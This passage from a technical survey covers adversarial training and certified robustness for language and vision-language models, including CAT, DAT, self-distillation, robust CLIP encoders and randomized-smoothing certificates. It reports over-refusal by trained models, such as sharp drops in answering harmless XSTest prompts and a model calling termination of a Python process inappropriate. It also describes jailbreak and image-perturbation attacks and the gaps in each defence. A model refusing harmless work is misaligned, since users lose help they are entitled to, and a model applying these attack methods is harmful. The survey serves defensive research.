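The perturbation budget ε was small, between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token embedding. As with text classifiers, a ball of this size around a token's embedding probably contains no other token, and the attacker in training can't add tokens. A suffix attack therefore lies outside the perturbation set, and Xhonneux and colleagues had to test whether CAT protected against it. On five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, CAT substantially reduced the success of GCG and of two attacks that produce readable jailbreaks.

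CAPO (continuous-adversarial preference optimisation) uses the same perturbations with a loss similar to that of direct preference optimisation. It compares the trained model p with the original model p₀, which sees the prompt without the perturbation:

m = log[ p(r | x + δ) / p₀(r | x) ] − log[ p(h | x + δ) / p₀(h | x) ]

CAPO trains the model to minimise (m − 1/(2β))², where m is the margin. With β = 0.25, the target is m = 2, and a larger margin raises the loss. (The paper prints a minus sign before the square, which would drive m away from its target.) Because this loss keeps the model close to the original, CAPO doesn't use harmless training data.

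Whether CAT or CAPO works better depends on the model. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, reran both methods with the public code and averaged the success rates of direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. On Mistral-7B, the average fell from 85% to 10% with CAT and to 44% with CAPO. On Llama-2-7B, it fell from 11.25% to 10.63% with CAT and to zero with CAPO.

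### Latent adversarial training and MixAT

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations in a model's hidden layers instead of the token embeddings. Casper and others first used it without a target, so the perturbation only had to raise the loss on the desired output. Sheshadri and others later applied LAT to harmful behaviours that persist after safety training.

In Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, suffix attacks broke the released LAT model on 9% of requests and a CAT model on 4%. Altinisik and colleagues' analysis also supports perturbing the first layer of models that generate text. But the LAT and CAT models had different training set-ups, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of which layer is perturbed.

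MixAT, which Dékány and others introduced in 2025, uses some discrete attacks to change a training prompt's tokens and also perturbs the prompt's embeddings. Its running time is comparable to CAT's. It covers rewritten prompts far outside the small balls in embedding space that CAT covers, but only the kinds of rewriting its developers included.

### Two uses of the KL divergence

Many recent versions of CAT replace the utility term with a KL divergence on harmless prompts:

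E over harmless x of KL( p₀(x) ‖ p(x) )

This term resembles the KL term in TRADES but has a different purpose. The TRADES term produces robustness by comparing predictions on a clean and an attacked image. The term above compares two models on the same unaltered prompt to maintain ordinary behaviour, while the towards and away terms produce the robustness.

This term is zero if training leaves the language model unchanged. Raising the term's weight therefore keeps the model closer to the original, including its vulnerability to jailbreaks, whereas a higher weight in TRADES makes a classifier more robust.

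### A theory of embedding perturbations

CAT succeeds against token attacks even though they lie outside its perturbation set. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies why in a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer with linear attention. The prompt lists N worked examples, each pairing an input with a number computed from it by an unknown linear rule, and the model must apply the same rule to a new input.

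Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead perturbs the last M inputs themselves, by up to ρ each. Fu and Wang proved that the worst-case error is at most of the order

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴), plus a constant

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. The training radius ε appears in the denominator. Perturbing embeddings more strongly in training therefore lowers the bound for an attack on the inputs.

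In this model, training with a large ε makes the transformer respond less to its examples. With the embedding matrix held fixed, the prediction shrinks towards zero as ε grows. A model that ignores its context can't be misled by it, and the constant in the bound accounts for the resulting errors. Over-refusal in a chatbot may be a similar effect, though the theory doesn't include harmless requests.

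The bound supports their explanation of why CAT works less strongly than Fu and Wang say, because an upper bound can fall while the true error stays the same, and the proof covers only regression in a linear model. The embedding matrix also changes during training. Raising ε from 0 to 2 divides the fraction in the bound by 17 if all the matrix's singular values are 1, but hardly changes it if they are all 10. Training could therefore make the perturbations insignificant by enlarging the embeddings, which Miyato and colleagues had prevented in text classifiers by normalising them.

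Based on this bound, Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of the singular values and called the resulting method ER-CAT. They measured usefulness by how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older reference model. On Vicuna-7B, switching from CAT to ER-CAT raised this win rate from 37% to 65%, but it also raised the success rate of suffix attacks from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the switch lowered the win rate from 46% to 30%. The ER-CAT runs also gave the adversarial loss only a fifth of the weight it had in CAT, which could by itself preserve usefulness. Varying the strength of the penalty made little difference, so the experiments don't provide much support for the theory.

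### Short suffixes against long ones

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more computation to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, used a similar regression model to work out how long the training suffixes need to be. The attacker appends M extra examples and may shift each of their inputs by a limited amount. The part of the error bound that depends on suffix length is of the order

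N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

The exponents differ because training acts on the model's weights. A suffix affects the prediction in proportion to its share of the prompt, so its contribution to the squared error grows with M_test². When the attack dominates the training loss, training against a suffix of length M_train shrinks the weights roughly in proportion to 1/M_train², which becomes 1/M_train⁴ in the squared error.

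If an attacker makes the suffix four times as long, doubling the suffix length used in training keeps the bound at the same level. The result concerns growth rates and contains unknown constants, so it doesn't mean that training on 10-token suffixes protects against 100-token ones. It also assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the original prompt.

Fu and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% at every test length. It took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

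For GCG, the correlation between attack success and √M_test / M_train was above 0.7 on every model. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm the square root, because any rule in which longer attacks help the attacker and longer training suffixes help the defender would predict some correlation.

The correlation was inconsistent for attacks not used in training, partly because training had reduced the success rates of two of them to nearly zero. The length of the training suffixes also made little difference when a second language model rewrote the whole request. On Vicuna-7B, this attack succeeded on 84% of requests before training and on 42% to 55% afterwards, with no steady improvement as the training suffixes got longer.

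### Distributional Adversarial Training

A model can resist every perturbation of the requests it has seen in training and still answer when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to the small number of prompts in the training set. A more thorough search for perturbations of the same prompts doesn't fix this.

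Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), produces new prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt. A diffusion language model learns prompts and answers jointly, so it can also start from a harmful answer and fill in prompts that would lead to it. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the 16 that worked best against the target model. They then applied CAT to these prompts and used the KL term for harmless prompts.

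The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours that were not in the training data. The first five columns of figures give attack success rates. Under "Any attack", a behaviour counts as broken if at least one attack succeeds, and repeated sampling of the plain request is included as an attack. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the last column gives the share that the model answered.

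| Training | Suffix search | Rewriting by a second model | Random variations | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts without CAT | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
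| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from the diffusion prompts, the kind of attack it trained on. Against suffix search it did slightly worse than CAT. The gain still matters because diffusion prompts broke every earlier defence and also transfer well between models, but an attack that neither method had seen in training would be a fairer test. The row without CAT shows that new prompts alone aren't enough, since random variations still broke that model on 88% of requests.

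Hu and colleagues also varied the number of diffusion prompts used in training. Increasing it from 1 to 16 per behaviour reduced the success rate of diffusion attacks from 54% to 22%. A model trained on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour resisted 39% of these attacks, compared with 78% for a model trained on the 16 most effective. Both models complied equally often with harmless requests.

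The argument for the method includes a theorem. If the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most η in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event), and the loss lies between −B and B, then the average robust losses on the two differ by at most 2Bη. Two losses in this range can't differ by more than 2B anyway, so the bound is informative only if η is below 1, and nobody knows η for real jailbreaks. The method also keeps only the most effective prompts, which changes the distribution that the theorem describes.

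DAT sets the perturbation budget ε to infinity, so only the number of gradient steps limits the attack. Developers don't have to tune ε, but they also have no bounded perturbation set within which to claim robustness. Taken literally, the objective is also impossible to satisfy. With no limit on δ, a harmful prompt's embeddings can become those of a harmless prompt of the same length, and training would still push the model to refuse. The short search and the KL term keep training away from this extreme.

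On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 93% of requests after training with CAT, 75% with MixAT and 18% with DAT. Without adversarial training, the figure was 100% for both Qwen2.5-14B and the smaller Llama-3-8B, so the larger model was not visibly more robust. However, a comparison of two models from different families isn't enough to determine whether scale helps, and the experiments in this line of work use open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

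### WARDEN

CAT averages its loss over all harmful prompts in a batch, so a few prompts that still succeed may have little influence on training. WARDEN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, gives them more weight by using the log-sum-exp loss of KL-based DRO. WARDEN leaves the attack unchanged and can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT.

Choosing the temperature of this loss well was essential. For CAPO on Mistral-7B, recomputing the temperature for every batch reduced average attack success from 44% without reweighting to 21%, while using a fixed temperature raised it to 54%.

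Some of WARDEN's gains came with over-refusal. On Llama-3-8B with CAT, the version that gradually learns its temperature reduced average attack success from 6.25% to zero, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 100% to 65%. Recomputing the temperature for each batch kept that share at 100% but reduced attack success only to 4.5%. On Zephyr-7B with CAPO, recomputing the temperature reduced attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The paper's discussion of over-refusal omits the Zephyr-7B result.

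The smaller improvements may be noise. The test set has only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes the success rate of a single attack by 2.5 points. Retraining CAT on Llama-3-8B gave an average success rate of 6.25%, but the released CAT model had 1.25%, a difference as large as many of the gains from reweighting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that WARDEN doesn't guarantee protection against attacks unlike those in its training data.

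### Adversarial Self-Distillation

CAT and DAT train the model towards a fixed refusal, which in CAT is always "Sorry, I can't do that." Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 responses to plain harmful requests from the released DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B and found that 99.66% were this same sentence. Training had also made refusals in other words far less likely than in the original model.

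Such a model has learned to refuse at the start of an answer, but not after the answer has begun to comply. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues forced its answer to start with eight tokens of a compliant reply, it no longer refused directly. It usually produced broken text and occasionally complied.

Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) trains on the model's own answers instead. The student receives an attacked prompt and writes an answer. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the original request, which it would normally refuse. At each token of the student's answer, training reduces

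KL( student's next-token probabilities ‖ teacher's next-token probabilities )

Suppose that midway through a harmful answer, the student continues with probability 0.9 and switches to refusing with probability 0.1, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 1.15. If the student's probabilities move to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence falls to 0.03. Only answers that a judge model rates as harmful count toward this term, and a similar term on harmless prompts keeps the student close to the teacher.

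Like TRADES, ASD compares predictions on a clean and an attacked input. But ASD keeps the clean predictions fixed, so the student can't reduce the loss by making both predictions equally uninformative. The method depends on a teacher that refuses reliably. For Llama-3-8B, Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave the teacher, but not the student, an instruction saying that the request was harmful.

They also proved that the student's probability of recovering, by eventually refusing, differs from the teacher's by at most √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete continuations from some point in an answer. With K = 0.02 the difference is at most 0.1, so if the teacher recovers 90% of the time, the student must recover at least 80% of the time. At K = 2 the bound is 1, which holds for any two probabilities and so guarantees nothing. The training loss only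 approximates K, so the bound motivates the method but does not certify that a trained student will recover.

| Model and training | Any attack | XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 14% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
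| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 8% | 44.0% |

The attack success rates for DAT are higher than the 18% and 36% that Hu and colleagues reported for the same two models. When a second model rewrote the requests, the attack succeeded on 35% and 38% of them in these tests, compared with 0% and 8% in the earlier ones, so the result depends heavily on how testers implement an attack and how many attempts they allow.

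ASD's own figures also need some caution because its training used suffix search, rewriting, random variations and diffusion prompts, all of which appear in the test, though against different harmful behaviours. ASD also lacks CAT's main advantage, low compute use, because it makes about 228,000 attempts in each round to find new attacks on the current model.

### The cost in harmless requests

Adversarial training can make a chatbot much worse at answering ordinary requests while barely changing its scores on multiple-choice exams. In Hu and colleagues' tests, CAT lowered Llama-3-8B's score on the MMLU exam by 0.1 points but reduced the share of XSTest prompts it answered by almost 20 percentage points. In Fu and Wang's experiments, CAT reduced Mistral-7B's win rate from 91% to 16%.

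Over-refusal after ASD seems to depend on surface features of the prompt. The original Qwen model refused 8% of XSTest prompts that use a dangerous-sounding word in a harmless sense. DAT raised this to 20% and ASD to 68%. In one response, the ASD model described terminating a Python process as inappropriate, then gave the commands. However, it refused fewer harmless questions about historical events than the DAT model did (44% compared with 56%).

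The term for harmless prompts greatly reduces over-refusal. After one round of ASD, Llama-3-8B answered 75.6% of XSTest prompts when trained with this term and none when trained without it. The term's effectiveness depends on the prompts it covers, and ordinary conversations contain few requests that merely look dangerous. For the final Llama model, Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore drew half of these prompts from collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. That model still answered only 44% of XSTest prompts, compared with 80% for the original model.

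A developer can recover some usefulness by giving the KL term more weight or using fewer attack steps. Hu and colleagues varied both for DAT on Llama-3-8B and found better combinations of robustness and compliance than CAT or MixAT offered. But when they tuned DAT to answer nearly as many harmless prompts as the original model, it was only about as robust to diffusion prompts as the earlier methods. Diffusion prompts had succeeded against models trained with those methods on 77% to 94% of requests.

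## Robust image inputs for vision-language models

Many chatbots accept images as well as text. In these vision-language models, the image is the easier input to attack. It is a list of pixel values, as in image classification, so norm balls, PGD and adversarial training apply to it in much the same way.

### From pixels to the language model

Many open vision-language models process images with CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. The image encoder φ turns a picture into a vector, the text encoder ψ does the same for text, and training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture x, CLIP compares φ(x) with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". It picks the phrase with the highest cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

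LLaVA, the model used in most of the experiments below, uses only the image encoder. A small projection layer converts the encoder's output into vectors similar to token embeddings, which the language model takes as input along with the user's text. The encoder stays fixed while the projection layer and language model are trained.

All these steps have gradients, so an attacker can follow the language model's loss back to the pixels:

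max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens of y, x + δ, prompt)

Here y is the correct caption or answer. In a targeted attack, y is text the attacker chooses, and the attacker minimises the loss instead. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applied ordinary PGD to the image input of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision and left the question unchanged.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran targeted attacks on LLaVA with six target texts, such as a link to a website or a false financial warning. At ε = 2/255, a change they describe as completely imperceptible, LLaVA produced the exact target text in all 150 trials. The victim of such an attack may be a user who finds the altered image online and shows it to a chatbot.

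Vision-language models that use the same image encoder also share its weaknesses. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use CLIP but pair it with different language models. Images altered to mislead OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's caption score from about 116 to 25.5.

### TeCoA and FARE

Since the attack passes through the image encoder, developers can try to make the encoder robust and leave the rest of the model alone. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and others introduced, treats CLIP as an ImageNet classifier and applies PGD training to φ:

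min over φ of E[ max over z of −log( exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))) ) ]

Here z is any image within ε of x, tₖ is the phrase for class k, and t_y is the phrase for the correct class. CLIP's training loss also divides the cosines by a temperature, which this formula omits. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original version used only two PGD steps and ε = 1/255. Later comparisons, including those below, use stronger settings.

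Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with this loss. It uses only the ImageNet classes, so training can distort the vectors of images outside those classes. It also doesn't depend on the length of φ(z). If training tripled the length of every vector, the loss would stay the same, but LLaVA's projection layer would receive inputs three times as large as those it was trained on.

Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps a frozen copy φ₀ of the original encoder and trains φ to give altered pictures the vectors that φ₀ gives the clean ones:

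min over φ of E[ max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

The unaltered picture is one of the candidates for z, so a low loss also means that clean pictures keep nearly the same vectors. The projection layer and language model therefore still receive the kind of input they were trained on, and a developer can swap in the new encoder without retraining them. Adversarial Self-Distillation uses a frozen copy in a similar way for text.

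Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that the cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖/‖φ₀(x)‖. If the original vector φ₀(x) has length 10 and training moves it by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. This bound supports zero-shot classification but doesn't cover a language model's output, so the evidence for swapping encoders in LLaVA is experimental.

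FARE needs two passes through ImageNet, which take about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table shows LLaVA's results with each encoder. The caption columns give CIDEr scores on the COCO dataset, which measure agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. The answer columns give accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures.

| Encoder (training budget) | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Answers, clean | Answers, 2/255 | Answers, 4/255 |
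| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on clean images. Under attack, its captions are also better, but its answers are slightly worse at the larger training budget. Both methods make LLaVA worse at reading text in images. On TextVQA, which tests this, clean accuracy fell from 37.1% to 27.6% with FARE and 20.7% with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

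No targeted attack at 4/255 succeeded in 150 trials against either encoder trained at that budget, but the test counted only exact copies of the target text as successes. An attacker who only wants a wrong caption can still do a lot of damage, since attacks at the same budget cut FARE's caption score by more than half.

Several later methods also keep the encoder close to the original CLIP but differ in what they preserve. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PMG-AFT, which matches the original model's predictions instead of its vectors, and AdvFLYP, which matches both while training on captioned images from the web. The paper's own method, TRAG, limits how far the vectors may drift, using a separate constraint for each image based on the text encoder's responses.

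### Robust encoders trained on web data

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that staying close to the original CLIP limits how robust an encoder can become. The alternative is to train on attacked pictures from the start. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this for ΔCLIP in *Double Visual Defense*, using PGD to alter pictures so that they no longer matched their captions. Training used about 5.8 billion image samples and took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs. Most of it used small pictures and two PGD steps, which reduced the computation needed.

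They then trained LLaVA with this encoder, and in a second version also attacked the pictures while LLaVA learned to follow instructions.

| Encoder and LLaVA training | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Answers, clean | Answers, 4/255 | Answers, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| FARE (4/255) | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
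| ΔCLIP, ordinary training | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial training at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

(FARE's scores differ from those in the previous table partly because the two teams sampled different test images.)

With ordinary LLaVA training, ΔCLIP nearly doubled FARE's scores at 4/255 and lost almost nothing on clean images. ΔCLIP is a larger network than the other two encoders, which could explain some of the gain, but size alone doesn't account for it. Malik and colleagues tested AdvXLCLIP-L, a robust encoder trained on web data that is the same size as the original CLIP. At 8/255, it averaged a caption score of 41.6 on two datasets, compared with 13.0 for FARE, and 25.9% accuracy on four question-answering datasets, compared with 14.2%.

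These encoders have their own vector spaces, so developers can't swap them into an existing LLaVA as they can with FARE. Developers have to train the projection layer and language model to use the new vectors.

Adversarial training of LLaVA works only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues tried it with the original CLIP, the average caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under their strongest attack was zero. Wang and colleagues also report that this combination failed completely. A likely reason is that small pixel changes can alter a non-robust encoder's vectors so much that the language model cannot learn reliably from them. With the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training raised average answer accuracy under the strong attack from 25.9% to 30.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%.

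Measured robustness depends on the choice of attack as much for vision-language models as it does for classifiers. In Malik and colleagues' tests at 8/255, FARE scored 48.6 on COCO captioning when the attack used one correct caption as its label. The score fell to 17.9 when they used several captions and then attacked the images that had withstood the first attempts again at higher numerical precision.

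### A certificate for image and text together

These encoders have no proof of robustness, and they don't protect against changes to the text. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify a safety filter that labels a picture and its accompanying text as safe or unsafe. The certification covers an attacker who changes both the picture and the text. They tested the filter on memes in which the picture and the text each seem safe alone but are unsafe together.

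The attacker may change the picture by up to ε in ℓ2 distance and append up to d tokens to the text. The smoothed filter adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture, then removes much of it with a denoiser. In the part of the text where the attacker can add tokens, it replaces each token with a random one with probability β. It labels the picture-text pair unsafe if, over many noisy copies, the share classified as unsafe exceeds a threshold τ.

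Separate certificates for the picture and the text can't simply be combined into a joint one, because each assumes that the other input stays the same. The joint proof extends the argument for Gaussian smoothing. It uses the likelihood of a noisy picture-text pair under the attacked input, divided by its likelihood under the original input. This ratio is the product of a ratio for the text and a ratio for the picture, and the worst possible filter votes "unsafe" only where the product is low.

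With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the guaranteed share of unsafe votes after the attack is approximately

β^d · Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/β^d) − ε/σ )

where p is the share before the attack, provided that 1 − p is smaller than β^d. The noise erases all d added tokens with probability β^d. If any of them survives, the worst possible filter can recognise the attack and vote "safe". In the remaining copies only the picture differs, so the Gaussian argument applies to them.

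Suppose p = 99.9%, β = 0.25, d = 3 and ε = σ. An attack on the image alone leaves at least 98% unsafe votes, and an attack on the text alone leaves at least 1.5%. A combined attack can reduce the share to 1.1%. With a threshold of 1.2%, both separate certificates would hold, but a joint certificate would fail.

The guaranteed share falls so quickly that a majority vote would be useless. At β = 0.25, even one added token reduces it to below 25%. Delattre and colleagues therefore use a threshold of 0.0046%, or about one vote in 22,000. They call this conservative, but a lower threshold makes certification easier. A single unsafe vote among 10,000 copies also exceeds this threshold, so the filter would probably flag many harmless pairs.

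The certified changes are small. The average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could add one token, compared with 3.99 for smoothing the image alone. A change of length 3.76, spread evenly over a 336 by 336 pixel image, alters each value by about 1.6/255. The average certified suffix was 3.07 tokens, while the suffixes in the jailbreak experiments described earlier had up to 120. These averages come from about 100 pairs, chosen because at least one method could certify something for them. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average text budget was 0.33 tokens.

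Certifying one pair took about 500 seconds on a current data-centre graphics card, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. Delattre and colleagues also tested MMCert, an older method that randomly drops tokens and image patches, and report that it certified none of 100 pairs. But when MMCert kept half of each input, its average share of unsafe votes was 12%, far above 0.0046%, so the comparison seems to have used a stricter threshold for MMCert.

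### Harmful content in an unaltered picture

A robust encoder limits the effect of altering a picture, but it doesn't make the language model refuse harmful requests. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful prompts together with a picture. With the unaltered picture, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 prompts using the original CLIP, 14 using the robust encoder TeCoA and 13 using another, FARE. When they optimised the picture as a jailbreak at 16/255, the count doubled to 24 with the original CLIP, but was only 14 with TeCoA and 15 with FARE. The robust encoders removed nearly all of the attack's effect at this budget, but not the harmful answers that LLaVA gave without it. Schlarmann and colleagues caution that stronger jailbreaks might succeed more often.

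When Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks on their adversarially trained models at 16/255, parts of the target text began to appear in the altered pictures. The attacks moved the robust models towards the chosen output by adding parts of that output to the picture, where a person could also see it.

An attacker can photograph a page of harmful instructions and give the model the picture. No pixel has been altered, so δ = 0. FARE trains the encoder to give such a picture nearly the same vectors as the original encoder did, including whatever they convey about the writing. Making the encoder unable to read text would also make it useless for road signs and documents. A safety filter might catch the picture, but hybrid smoothing only guarantees that an "unsafe" verdict survives small changes. If the filter labels the original pair safe, the certificate gives no protection.

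## Certificates for large language models

Randomized smoothing needs only a classifier's outputs, so it also works for language models that are too deep for interval bounds. Researchers randomly replace or hide tokens in many copies of a text, rather than adding Gaussian noise, and take a vote over the classifier's predictions. An attacked text and its original often turn into the same noisy copy, and the more often this happens, the less the attack can change the vote.

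### Random synonyms

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace every word of a text with a random choice from a set of up to K related words. The attacker may swap words for synonyms from a known table. Synonyms have overlapping sets, so the random choice often produces the same word for both. If the sets of the original and the substituted word share a fraction q of their members, the vote share of any label can change by at most

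1 − q₁·q₂·…·q_R

when the attacker changes R words. The top label is safe if it leads the second by more than twice this amount.

Suppose the two sets always share 98 of 100 words. Ten substitutions can then shift the vote by 0.18, so with two labels the top one needs more than 68% of the vote. Thirty-five substitutions can shift it by 0.51, so no lead is large enough. Ye and colleagues could still certify film reviews in which the attacker may replace every word, because some words have the same set as all their synonyms. This happens when chains of synonyms link a word to fewer than K others, so that its set is the whole group. In that case q is 1, and replacing the word with a synonym doesn't affect the vote.

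On IMDB, a small network had 88.47% clean and 65.58% certified accuracy with K = 20. With K = 100, certified accuracy rose to 81.16% and clean accuracy hardly changed. With K = 1,000, both fell below 68% because the random replacements changed the meaning too much. BERT reached 87.35% certified accuracy with the same method. On Amazon reviews, the small network's certified accuracy was only 24.92%.

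*Text-CRS* (2023) argues that choosing all synonyms with equal probability is unrealistic, and gives closer synonyms a higher probability. More seriously, the proof covers only substitutions in the defender's synonym table. Real attackers can use a larger table, generate substitutes with a language model, or misspell words.

### Random masking

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RanMASK, which hides a fixed share of the words at random in many copies of the text and takes a vote over the model's predictions. The attacker may replace up to r words with anything, and the method needs no synonym table.

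If a copy hides all the replaced words, it is identical for the original and the attacked text. The attack can therefore change only the copies that keep at least one of them. When 10 of 100 tokens remain, the share of such copies is

Δ = 1 − C(100 − r, 10) / C(100, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the worst case, all these copies had voted for the top class and now vote against it. The top class is sure of a majority only if its original probability is above 0.5 + Δ.

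| Changed tokens r | Chance Δ that a copy keeps one of them | Probability the top class needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | above 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.27 | above 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.42 | above 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.48 | above 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.53 | impossible |

The certificate therefore covers at most six substitutions, however reliable the classifier is. A longer text doesn't help if the method still keeps 10% of it, since each changed token has a one-in-ten chance of remaining. Keeping only 5 of the 100 tokens raises the limit to 12, but the classifier must then classify the text from five tokens. The certificate doesn't cover insertions, because the proof compares the original and altered texts position by position, and one extra word at the start shifts every word after it.

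Zeng and colleagues report that they could certify more than half of the texts in AG News against any change of up to five words. To do this they hid 90% of the words, which reduced clean accuracy to 91.1%, from 96.2% when they hid 40%. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, they report certificates for changes of up to two words, with clean accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 92.4% when they hid fewer words. Hiding 90% of the words in SST-2 left the classifier no better than guessing, because the sentiment of a sentence often depends on one or two words. Each certificate required 5,000 masked copies of the text. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) found that RanMASK, the method Zeng and colleagues used, loses more clean accuracy than other defences.

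These certified sizes depend on an approximation that can fail. Zeng and colleagues replace Δ with βΔ, where β is the probability that the classifier labels a masked copy of the original correctly, given that the copy keeps at least one of the attacked positions. The replacement is valid if β is known, but β depends on which positions the attacker chooses. They estimated β for random positions, found it close to the top class's overall probability p, and used p instead.

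Suppose p is 0.9 and the attacker changes five of the 100 tokens. With the approximation β = 0.9, the guaranteed share is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.416 = 0.525, so the text counts as certified. But the attacker may pick the five most informative tokens, and the classifier may have been right on every copy that kept at least one of them. Then β is 1 and the share can fall to 0.484. Without the approximation, the certificate for this text covers changes to only four tokens. *MaskPure* (2024) reuses the approximation, and *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents for a search.

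### CluCERT

Masked text is hard to read, and this lowers the top class's probability. An earlier method, SelfDenoise, has a language model fill in the hidden words, which is slow. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, do the following instead:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
2. The method hides some of these at random and fills the gaps with synonyms from word lists, without calling a model.
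3. It groups the resulting texts by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. The model labels the remaining texts, and the most frequent label wins.

With ChatGPT-3.5 as the model and 1,000 copies of each text, the average certified size was 3.51 words on AG News and 1.58 on SST-2, compared with 2.78 and 1.24 for RanMASK. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 1.16, compared with 0.80 for RanMASK. Preparing and labelling the copies was about 6.8 times faster than with SelfDenoise.

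CluCERT inherits RanMASK's approximation, which Wang and colleagues justify by assuming that two events are roughly independent. CluCERT's other steps weaken the proof further. The certified size is the number of changes to the shortened text, and one change to the original text can cause several of them. Suppose the first step keeps "slow", "great" and "fun" from a review, and the attacker changes an unimportant early word to "masterpiece". If the shortened text becomes "masterpiece", "slow" and "great", all three positions differ.

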